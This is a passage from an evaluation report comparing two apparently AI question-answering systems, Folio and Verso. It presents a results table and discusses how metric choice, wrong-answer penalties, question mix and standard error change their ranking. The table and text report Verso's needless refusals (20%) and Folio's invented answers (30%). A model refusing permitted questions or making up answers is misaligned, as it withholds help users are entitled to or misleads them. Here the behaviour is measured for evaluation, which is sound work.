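|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims | 39 of 780 (5%) | 24 of 320 (7.5%) | Folio |
| Answers with any unfaithful claim | 30 of 156 (19%) | 20 of 128 (16%) | Verso |
| Serious unfaithful claims | 6 | 12 | Folio |
| Answers with an important omission | 20 of 156 (13%) | 45 of 128 (35%) | Folio |
| Needless refusals | 4 of 160 (2.5%) | 32 of 160 (20%) | Folio |
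| Invented answers | 12 of 40 (30%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | Verso |
| Right responses | 154 of 200 (77%) | 146 of 200 (73%) | Folio |
| Right minus wrong responses | 154 − 42 = 112 | 146 − 22 = 124 | Verso |

The first two rows give different rankings because Folio makes twice as many claims per answer. Each of its claims is more likely to be faithful, but each answer has more chances to include an unfaithful one.

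The last two rows differ only in whether a wrong response loses points. If a right response earns one point and a wrong one loses $x$ points, Folio scores $154 - 42x$ and Verso $146 - 22x$, so Verso scores higher when $x$ is above 0.4. Someone who plans to repeat the answers without checking them should probably set $x$ well above that, while someone who will look up the passages anyway could set it near zero and prefer Folio.

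The mix of questions matters just as much. Folio responds correctly to 79% of the questions that the books answer and 70% of those they don't, while Verso's figures are 67.5% and 95%. Folio is ahead overall because only a fifth of the questions had no answer in the books. If more than about 31% had none, Verso would be ahead at these same rates.

Some of these differences could also be due to chance. The gap of four percentage points in right responses is about as large as its standard error, even before accounting for errors clustering within books, so it isn't a good reason to prefer Folio. The gap in invented answers, 30% versus 5%, is about three times its standard error, so it is much more likely to be real.
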